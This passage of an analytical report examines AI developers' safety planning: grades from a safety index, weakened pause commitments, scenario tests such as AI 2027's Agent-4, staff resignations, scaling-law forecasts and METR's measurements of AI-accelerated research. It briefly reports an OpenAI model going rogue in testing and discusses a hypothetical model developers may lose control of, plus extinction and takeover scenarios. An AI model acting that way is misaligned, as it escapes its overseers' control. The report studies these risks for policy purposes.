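| xAI | F | Made an early start, with no sign of work since |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | F | Nothing public |

The three leading companies earned their Ds for their research and their support for outside researchers. Reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at these companies, and no company has published an estimate of how likely its methods are to fail. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

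The grades have hardly changed since the index began. The first edition, in December 2024, gave Anthropic a C overall and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, according to the United Nations University. In summer 2025 no company scored above D for existential safety, and one reviewer told the Future of Life Institute that none had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan". That winter the highest grade was still D, and five of the eight companies failed, The Independent reported. The best grade has therefore risen by one notch, which could easily be noise because the panel has a new member and no fixed weights.

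The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their promises to pause. This is accurate, but some of the changes are older. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind said it would put development on hold if its safeguards weren't ready. In the next version it said only that it might, and the September 2025 version contained no such commitment. OpenAI weakened its promise in April 2025. Yet the institute still credited both companies with commitments to pause in the winter 2025 edition of its index. Only Anthropic and Meta changed their rules in 2026, so the index is better evidence of a steady retreat over two years than of a sudden one.

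### Testing a policy with a story

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, looks for gaps by writing out a detailed scenario. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes a race to superintelligence that ends either in human extinction or in a few people holding power permanently. Co-author Eli Lifland accepted in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that so much detail made the story less likely, but he thought the detail was worthwhile because it gives people specific hypotheses.

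AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains how to use such a story to test a policy. Someone proposing a policy writes a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone is following their own incentives. If the story can't be finished without good luck or an unusually selfless rival, the writer has found a weak point in the policy.

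The group's example is liability law, which would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is using a system called Agent-4 to speed up its AI research fiftyfold, but doesn't know whether Agent-4 is aligned with its developers' intentions. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it continues, but shutting the system down would give up its two-month lead over a Chinese company, DeepCent. If Congress had passed a strict liability law in 2026, it might have prevented some risky public releases. But Agent-4 is running inside the company, and the prospect of a lawsuit does little to settle whether OpenBrain should shut it down.

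Supporters of liability can reasonably answer that they may be worried about a different future, in which criminals misuse AI and courts still function, or that they may see liability as one useful measure among many. The AI Futures Project accepts both answers, but asks people who give the second to find a future in which their measure matters, and then to consider how much they had to change the story to get there.

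The same story can be used to test the safety frameworks. Agent-4 would cross any company's threshold for automated research. If Anthropic were in OpenBrain's place, neither of its commitments to delay would clearly apply, because a two-month lead is small and DeepCent may not have strong safeguards. Anthropic would have promised only to consider pausing. OpenAI's 2025 framework does better because its commitment to halt would apply. The exception for careless rivals covers only systems they have released, and DeepCent's models are internal. The ending would then depend on whether OpenAI's leaders kept that commitment with a Chinese company two months behind.

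### From criticism to a plan

In *AI 2040*, the group tried to write a plan that passes its own test. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. Companies in several countries then advance slowly, and all AI research is open, so governments can monitor it and enforce limits. The two sides also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the computing hardware the other needs for AI. *AI 2040* doesn't predict that anyone will adopt these policies, but it does predict what would happen if they did. It compares the plan with four alternatives that cover the main ways the United States might respond, and has supplements on its assumptions and on the danger of secret AI projects.

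Writing the story changed the authors' advice. In a draft, the two countries agreed to pause before either had an AI that could program better than any human. The authors then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, and that much of this technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, and they changed their priorities for the present as well. This is the best evidence for the method so far, because the authors can name a recommendation that would have been different without it. However, a planner using Dewar's approach would probably have found the same problem without writing a story, by listing what the agreement depended on.

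*AI 2040* shows how detailed a plan for superintelligence can be, but no company could carry it out. The plan depends on two rival governments making a deal within about three years, an assumption at least as open to doubt as any in the companies' own proposals.

The group has revised its forecasts repeatedly. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). A forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen before the median date as after it. An automated coder is an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

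Two of the reasons involve METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that AI can complete, judged by how long the tasks take people. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for this length from five and a half months to four. He also reduced the task length that an automated coder would need to manage 80% of the time from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the doubling time stayed at four months, the second change alone would bring the date forward by log₂(3) × 4 months, or a little over six months.

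Kokotajlo also estimated that real events were moving at about 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*, so two years of the story would take about three. Dates that can shift by more than a year between quarterly updates are a poor basis for a company's plan. But the critics' case depends on these dates less than it may seem, because Anthropic's policy has the same gap for a developer with a two-month lead whether the lead comes in 2028 or 2032. A later date only gives the company more time to fill the gap.

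### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic's team for the early stages of model training, resigned on 8 September 2026. His post on X had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026). He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that his main concern was recursive self-improvement, which he expected to produce systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he had no obvious financial reason to make Anthropic's technology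 sound powerful.

The replies from colleagues who stayed are more informative than the post. Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, confirmed that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work. He wrote that Anthropic was doing what it could, but admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. This admission is the critics' most useful piece of evidence, because Hubinger is well placed to know and it does not flatter his employer.

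Forlini complained that Coxon had left out the most essential question, what anyone is supposed to do about it. That complaint is fair, and it applies to much of the criticism in this field. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and resigned at the start of October, did propose a remedy in an essay for The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the essay. Robinson argued that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" but that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable, and he pointed to the company's failure to stop its own AI from going rogue during testing. He wrote that AI companies don't know how to prevent such failures, and he wants them to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

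The comparison with nuclear engineering is only partly reassuring. Nuclear engineers understand the physics of a reactor well enough to list most of the ways it can fail, and nobody can do that yet for an advanced AI model. Layers of backup therefore make sense, because they can catch failures that nobody predicted. OpenAI agrees in principle, having listed "defense in depth" among its safety principles in 2025, so Robinson's complaint is about pace and care. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The same week, it shelved the launch of its Astra model because the model had failed the company's own safety tests, so at least one layer seems to have worked.

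Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further on 8 October. His *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* urged safety-minded staff to quit. He also objects to the nearest thing the companies have to a technical plan, which is to have AI do much of the work of making AI safe. In 2023, OpenAI said it would eventually use AI to develop new alignment techniques, and it set up a team to build an automated alignment researcher. It disbanded the team the following year. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio calls it absurd to race to have today's untrustworthy models design their successors. His alternative, Scientist AI, starts with a system that makes honest predictions and doesn't act in the world. He believes developers could turn it into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics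 doubt that it would be as technically sound in practice as in theory, and think it may arrive too late to matter.

It is hard to say whether resigning helps. Coxon's resignation drew a public admission from Hubinger, but the admission mattered because Hubinger still worked at the company. If everyone willing to speak like that left, the companies would lose some of their most cautious staff, who are also the public's best witnesses to what happens inside.

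### Plans that nobody outside can see

The index grades what companies disclose, which the Future of Life Institute admits makes it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor strategy. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, received an F in the winter 2025 edition, when it was still developing a strategy, and another in summer 2026, when it had one but kept it private. The second F therefore doesn't show whether the strategy is any good.

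The evidence in the latest edition also stops at 3 June 2026, before the staff letter, Amodei's three steps, and the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. The pauses would probably have earned some credit. The proposals for joint action might have earned less, because the institute excludes documents mainly about what others, such as governments, should do. This exclusion is hard on a company that sincerely believes only joint action will work, but it is reasonable in an assessment of what the company itself would do.

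Hubinger's admission suggests that secrecy can't explain everything missing from Anthropic's published plans. If the company had a secret solution to alignment, its head of alignment science would presumably have heard of it. Anthropic may well have private plans for a crisis, and good reasons not to publish them. But a rule about when to stop can reassure a rival only if the rival knows about it, and that reassurance matters in the assurance game, where each company will wait if it trusts the other to wait.

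A more serious objection is that the institute sets an impossible standard. No laboratory or university has a research agenda that is highly likely to align superintelligence very soon, so a low grade partly reflects the state of the science. A critic can answer that a company that can't meet the standard shouldn't be building superintelligence. That position is coherent, but it is an argument for stopping, not for planning better. The companies have much less excuse on the other criteria, because Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't need a scientific breakthrough to write down what it would do after a serious warning sign and how it would stop its own executives from misusing a superintelligent system.

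### How far to trust a vivid story

The AI Futures Project acknowledges the dangers of its method. Writers can become more confident in a story simply because they have written it, while ignoring the parts that still confuse them. People also tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. The group thinks the biggest risk is becoming too attached to one scenario, so it wants policies that would work in many.

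The liability example shows how much can depend on a detail. If OpenBrain had a lead of a year instead of two months, it would have time to shut Agent-4 down and investigate, and the threat of ruinous damages might persuade it to do so. The test for unfollowed incentives also has a weakness. A reader of the group's essay objected that political leaders often act from ego or whim, so a story in which everyone pursues their interests may be less realistic than one in which they don't.

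One remedy is to start with several futures. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting scenarios. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and see what it changes. Using several scenarios makes it harder to become attached to one, though each has to be much less detailed than *AI 2027*.

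A policy's failure in the test is more informative than its success, because failure in a believable future reveals a gap even if that future is unlikely. Succeeding in one carefully written future shows very little, since the author may have chosen a convenient one. Even if the dates and ending of *AI 2027* are wrong, a developer might still find itself with a model it doesn't trust and a two-month lead over a rival.

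### Would a fixed plan be wrong?

The companies mainly reply that they have to plan one step at a time because nobody yet knows enough to write the plan the critics want. OpenAI listed "embracing uncertainty" among its principles in 2025, and Google DeepMind described its long safety paper as "a roadmap rather than a solution" because many research problems remained open. The Future of Life Institute quotes both in its summer 2025 edition.

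This is a good answer to the few critics who want the technical details settled now. *AI 2040*, by contrast, expects the future to differ from its story, and quotes Dwight Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything. It calls for companies to work out in advance what they would do in several situations and to revise the answers as they learn.

*Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay Anthropic published in 2023, describes three possible futures, in which making AI safe turns out to be fairly easy, difficult, or perhaps impossible. It gives a response for each. In the pessimistic future, Anthropic would provide evidence that existing safety techniques were insufficient and push for a halt to AI progress. Most developers have not published scenarios tied to decisions in this way. But the essay lacks a signpost for judging which of the three futures Anthropic is in. Three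 years later, Hubinger said the company was not clearly on track to solve the problem, which could be equally true in the difficult future and the impossible one. Anthropic could say now what evidence would make it choose between them, even without knowing how to align superintelligence.

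## Can AI progress be forecast well enough to plan around?

To find out which of its three scenarios it is in, Anthropic would need something it can measure and, preferably, predict. Developers can already predict very accurately, before they pay for a training run, how well a model will guess the next word of a text. Planners would find it more useful to know when AI will be able to run a research laboratory or shut down a power grid, but those forecasts are much less accurate.

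### What developers forecast well

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous quantity of text. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that researchers score the model by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over the text. This average is the model's loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of −ln(0.5), or about 0.69.

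Loss falls in a remarkably regular way as developers use more computing power. The usual formula, a scaling law, is

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training. Researchers find a, b and c by fitting the curve to models they have already trained. The exponent b is negative, so loss falls as C grows. The constant c is a floor that no amount of computing power can get below, because text is partly unpredictable.

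Suppose a company trains three small models with 1, 100 and 10,000 units of computing power, and their losses are 1.40, 1.00 and 0.80. The first hundredfold increase cut the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.20. If each hundredfold increase halves the distance to the floor, the floor must be 0.60, and a model trained with a million units should have a loss of 0.70. (In the formula, a is 0.8, b is about −0.15 and c is 0.6.) The company now has a good estimate of its big model's loss, after using only about 1% of the computing power needed to train that model.

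OpenAI did this when developing GPT-4. Trial and error was impractical for such a large training run, so its researchers fitted the curve to smaller models, some trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), they made their prediction shortly after the run started, without using partial results, and it was very accurate.

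OpenAI also tried to predict how well GPT-4 would solve short programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. These predictions were also good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On another test, which asks whether someone was right to take a bet given the odds, earlier models had done worse as they got bigger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI concluded that some capabilities "remain hard to predict".

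The formula also predicts loss only for a given amount of computing power and a given training method. To forecast dates, a company would have to estimate separately when anyone will have that much computing power and whether researchers will have found a better training method by then.

### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on the same set of its own code, which they had not seen in training. The table also roughly converts each loss L into the average probability that the model gave to the right token (a geometric average, e^−L). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) admits that publishing the losses gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but he wants developers to use the measure when they set shared limits.

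| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation and the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Major results on open mathematical problems |
| An unreleased model | 0.732 | 48% | – |

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. Those values correspond to an average probability of about 50%, only slightly better than the unreleased model. Pachocki doesn't know what the abilities will be and suspects that nobody may be testing for them.

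In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer pace, loss would take two and a half months to fall from 0.732 to 0.70 and four months to fall to 0.68. At the older pace, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and nearly two and a half years to reach 0.68. Pretraining loss is the quantity that developers predict best, yet the date it reaches a given level depends almost entirely on which period's trend a forecaster extends.

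OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and Brockman described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that this backlog accounts for most of the jump and that METR should have said so. The data fit this explanation reasonably well. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If gw is right, the pace of progress should drop once OpenAI has caught up.

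The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but the test set is small. Puzzlingly, two broader measures of capability show no such break in trend. On 5 December METR suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

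Data from a second company should help identify the cause. Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve on 4 December (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). If other developers' curves bend at different times, delays inside OpenAI become a more likely explanation than something that affected the whole field.

### Why loss doesn't tell you what a model can do

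OpenAI seems to have discovered what its 0.76 model could do mainly by using it. Pachocki recalls that soon after the company switched to the model, solutions to long-open mathematical problems began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment on the curve that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

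One reason is that loss is an average over millions of tokens, while a single wrong step can make a difficult task fail. Suppose a proof needs 100 correct steps and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the proof less than 1% of the time. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. A smooth improvement of about five percentage points in per-step accuracy therefore takes the model from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

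Schaeffer and Koyejo (2024) showed that a model's multiple-choice score depends on how much probability it gives to the particular wrong answers on offer, which can't be inferred from its loss on ordinary text. Du (2024) pointed out that some abilities appear only once loss falls below a certain level, so a developer can't foresee them from weaker models. However, Ramapuram and Krajewski (2025) found formulas that predict benchmark accuracy from the size of the training run. They tested these formulas on models of up to 17 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. More importantly, this kind of forecasting can work only for dangers that people have already thought of and written a test for.

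Loss also doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, to teach it to reason at length, write software and use tools. Kaplan notes that loss doesn't reflect this stage. OpenAI's curve shows almost no change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet in those years chatbots became able to reason through hard problems and write software.

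Predicting an AI's effects on society takes more than predicting its capabilities. How much damage an AI that finds software flaws does, for example, will depend on who has it, what it costs to run, and whether the people who maintain the software can fix the flaws before criminals exploit them. A company that can predict its next model's loss to two decimal places still needs scenarios, because they can include these factors and scaling laws don't.

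### Forecasting AI that does AI research

Developers have the best view of how quickly AI is taking over their own research, and their forecasts of this are easier to check. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman and Pachocki announced internal goals of an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki described the second as a system that could carry out larger research projects on its own. Altman warned that OpenAI might fail completely at these goals.

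September 2026 has passed, and the first goal looks roughly right. By then, OpenAI's models were well beyond any intern in mathematics, but AI was less reliable at ordinary office work. Cornelißen cites a November benchmark of coding work in a simulated company, where the best AI agents passed nearly two thirds of the individual checks but fully completed only 8 of 101 tasks. A manager might be very impressed by such an intern and still not trust it to do important work unsupervised. "Intern" is vague enough that OpenAI could say it met the goal and a sceptic could disagree.

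A goal is also a slightly odd forecast, because the company can make it come true by spending more on it. The intern goal is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI can plan its own research about a year ahead, but weaker evidence about March 2028, now fifteen months away. Pachocki wrote in November that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

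The most careful measurement comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). They used Anthropic's version of an index that puts many benchmark scores on one scale, and found that Anthropic's score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

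Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR's overall judgement was "around twice" for well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On that split, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

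Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's public wording in August was even less helpful, saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same document conceded that the company might plausibly have passed that factor, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Because the measurement could be anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, the choice of method largely determines whether the result passes the threshold of 2.

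The best objection to METR's interpretation comes from nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI agents with this because they were not yet good enough to help much. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, perhaps because the same one-off improvement reached it later. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about 2026.

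Future values of Anthropic's index should show which explanation is right. If the acceleration came from a one-off improvement, the index would keep rising at its new, steady rate. If AI's help with research is driving it, the rate should keep increasing as the models improve. Anyone with access to the index could write down now what each explanation predicts for next summer.

In September 2026, Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate calls for caution because it relies on ratings by Claude models. Sarma and colleagues proposed a signpost of AI automating more than half of AI research. The 26% figure is about half that level, but leading work under supervision is less demanding than automating it.

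This 26% is easy to confuse with a speed-up. If people handed over 26% of their work and AI finished it instantly, the rest would still take 74% of the original time, so research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. METR's larger figure is still possible, because Claude also helps with work that people lead and can run experiments nobody would otherwise have attempted. Even so, people could easily make quite different plans for the same company depending on whether they hear "a quarter of our research" or "twice as fast."

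Google DeepMind's report in October seemed to contradict both figures. The company had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, although one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

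In an interview published the following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has led the laboratory since Hassabis stepped down, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The two statements are compatible if progress would otherwise have slowed, and Anthropic's doubling test would also miss that case. Both statements are the company's descriptions of itself, based on measures it chose, and no outsider has done for Google what METR did for Anthropic.

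Planners also need to know whether the acceleration will continue. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the coming year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He is right to call it naive, because there is so little data since the pace changed.

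Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. The second prediction depends on how much each round of self-improvement yields. The process accelerates, even without extra computing power, if each round yields more than the one before, and fades out if each round yields less.

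These cases are hard to tell apart using early measurements. Suppose the first round produces a gain of 10. If each later gain is 0.8 times the one before, the total is 18 after two rounds and about 45 after ten, and it never passes 50. If each gain is 1.2 times the one before, the total is 22 after two rounds but about 260 after ten. METR's range for the present speed-up, 1.1 to 2.9, is too wide to reliably distinguish 18 from 22. A company should therefore have a plan for each case, and I would be suspicious of anyone confident about which one it will need.

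### Dates for general AI

Company leaders give similar dates, but for different milestones. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65% (Digg, 2026, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). He uses the term to mean AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can.

Hassabis, his fellow co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), but he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested a test that most people would fail: train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Clark's forecast for 2028 is about a different capability, an AI that can build its own successor.

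In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked an outside panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the forecasts. Assuming that this happens by 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions.

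Some of the twenty-year gap comes from the word "every" in the institute's question. If AI overtook the best professionals in 99 of 100 occupations by 2030 and in the last one in 2050, the right answer would be 2050, even though the world would have changed almost beyond recognition long before then. The panel also answered before AI progress accelerated in the summer and before the autumn's results in mathematics. But some of the gap surely reflects real disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they agree on definitions.

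It isn't obvious whom to believe. Leaders see models that nobody else has seen, but short dates also help them raise money and recruit. The panel has less to gain from any particular answer, but it also has less information. The wording of the question can matter more than who answers it. In one large survey of AI researchers that the RAND study discusses, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Different framings of the same question moved the answer by ten to fifteen years.

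Forecasts of AI progress have also mostly moved earlier. In that survey, the estimated date for machines outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. One METR researcher published predictions for the whole of 2026 on 14 January and within weeks found those for software engineering far too conservative (Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*). Forecasters who made full use of what they knew would move their dates later about as often as earlier. A run of revisions in one direction suggests that they have been reacting too slowly, so a planner might reasonably move the panel's dates somewhat earlier, though nobody can say by how much.

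### How far ahead these forecasts are useful

Errors in growth rates compound, which limits how far ahead even a good trend is useful. Cornelißen reports that, in METR's measurements, the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time now doubles about every 3.6 months. If the true doubling time is 5 months, a forecast based on the reported rate will be too high by a factor of about 1.4 after six months, 3.6 after two years, and 13 after four years.

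The measure is also rough. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of its main authors warned that people overstate its precision and often misread it as the length of time an AI can work by itself. It measures how much human labour the AI can replace.

With that in mind, these seem like sensible limits:

| Forecast | Useful range | Decisions it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from computing power | One training run | How large a run to pay for; when testing and security must be ready |
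| Length of software tasks | About six months | Hiring evaluators; building harder tests and better monitors |
| Speed of AI research | About a year, as a range | How early to start on safeguards |
| Arrival of general AI | Too uncertain for a schedule | Which slow preparations to begin now |

In the third row, the range is more useful than its midpoint. If a dangerous capability was three years away at the old pace, it is 28 months away at 1.3 times that pace, 18 months at twice the pace, and a year at three times the pace. A safeguard that takes 15 months to build would be ready in time in the first two cases and three months late in the last. A company that plans around "about twice as fast" will think it has three months to spare. It could instead start building now, or decide in advance to slow down if the index reaches a level that only the fastest case would produce. Anthropic looked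 ahead over roughly the same range when it declared in November, based on expected progress, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

The RAND study recommends timing each decision by the evidence most relevant to it. Safety measures should follow tests of what models can do, while changes that help workers can wait until AI actually affects jobs. Another signpost it suggests is AI completing several-week software projects on its own. The study also warns that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives this decade.

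Forecast dates for AGI can still justify work that takes years and is useful whenever AGI arrives, such as security that could keep a hostile state from stealing a model. If that security takes three years to build and AGI could come in 2029, a developer has to begin now, and would lose little by being early. The dates are a poor basis for plans that succeed only if the date is right, such as borrowing heavily against profits expected from AGI in 2029.

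## Does scenario planning improve decisions?

Forecasts can support an AI company's plans for about a year ahead. Beyond that, the company would have to rely on scenarios. If scenario planning doesn't improve decisions where it is already established, AI companies lose little by neglecting it.

Researchers have rarely tested whether scenario planning improves decisions. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) count 23 distinct ways of building scenarios and note that few have been tested for effectiveness. Many scholars in the field distrust experiments because a laboratory removes the complexity that makes strategy hard. Testing real companies is also difficult because most keep their planning methods private, and a good decision can turn out badly through luck or a rival's move.

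Recent work hasn't closed the gap. Chermack and colleagues refer to the method's "proven advantages" in their introduction to a 2026 journal issue on the subject, but also say the field lacks standard, objective criteria for judging a scenario's quality. None of the issue's four articles is a controlled trial. They are a review of company reports, an essay on intuition, a method for valuing investments and an insider's account of NASA.

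Scenario planning could make predictions more accurate, lead managers to choose strategies that are easier to change, or help them notice sooner that a strategy has stopped working. The evidence for each of these effects is quite different.

### Do companies with better foresight earn more?

Consultants often cite *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (2018), in which Rohrbeck and Kum followed large European companies for seven years. In autumn 2008, they asked managers 35 questions about their company's foresight, such as whether it scanned for new technology and whether people challenged basic assumptions. Ten more questions covered how complex and changeable the company's business environment was. They scored each company's foresight by its weakest part, and its need for foresight by the higher of complexity and changeability.

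A company was "vigilant" if its foresight matched its need, "neurotic" if it had more than it needed, and "vulnerable" or "in danger" if it had less. Of the 83 companies with usable answers, 36% were vigilant and 16% neurotic. By 2015 the vigilant companies averaged 16% profitability, compared with 12% for the whole sample. The widely quoted "33% more profitable" comes from this difference. Their market value had grown by 75%, compared with an average of 25%.

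These differences are large, but the sample is tiny. Rohrbeck and Kum found profit figures for 70 companies and market values for only 42. They report that 40% of vigilant companies rose in their industry's profit ranking and 5%, meaning one company, fell, so there were about 20 vigilant companies and about eight of them rose. Rohrbeck and Kum treated any gap above 15% as significant instead of running a statistical test. The companies were also rated by their own managers, many of whom worked in foresight or innovation.

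The direction of causation is also unclear. Rohrbeck and Kum checked whether well-run companies simply have both good profits and good foresight, and found the opposite in 2008, when the most profitable companies were less well prepared than the least profitable ones. That helps their case, but companies near the bottom of a ranking have more room to rise, and some would have recovered anyway. This could explain part of the vigilant companies' climb, but not why they ended up above average.

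The neurotic companies were 37% less profitable than the vigilant ones, and their market value shrank by 6%. There can't have been many of them, so this is only a hint that a company can do too much foresight. *Scenario planning strategic practice and top management* (2012), a case study, describes a similar problem in a top management team that used scenarios extensively. The team could see far-off events but had trouble interpreting and acting on nearer ones.

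Even if the results are right, they don't transfer easily to AI. Rohrbeck and Kum measured foresight in general, including customer research and investment in start-ups. They also allowed seven years for the benefits to appear, which is a long time in AI, since seven years ago OpenAI had just finished releasing GPT-2.

### Better predictions

Most people are too sure of their forecasts. Paul Schoemaker, who has spent much of his career promoting scenarios, tested whether they help in four experiments, reported in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). Two were on confidence ranges and two on whether people's beliefs are consistent. In the first two, MBA students estimated quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share and gave a range around each estimate. After working with scenarios, they were less confident and gave wider ranges.

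*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) points out that Schoemaker's test had no control group, and that a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek, which had one, found the reverse. In that experiment, psychology undergraduates forecast matters such as world population and Chicago's murder rate decades ahead, and became more confident after reading scenarios. They knew less about their questions than Schoemaker's students did, which may explain the difference.

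Wider ranges are an improvement only if the old ones were too narrow. Schoemaker thought scenarios work by using one bias to cancel another, though nothing ensures that the two biases cancel exactly. Detail makes a story more believable than it should be, so a vivid account of an unlikely future could correct someone who had dismissed that future too quickly.

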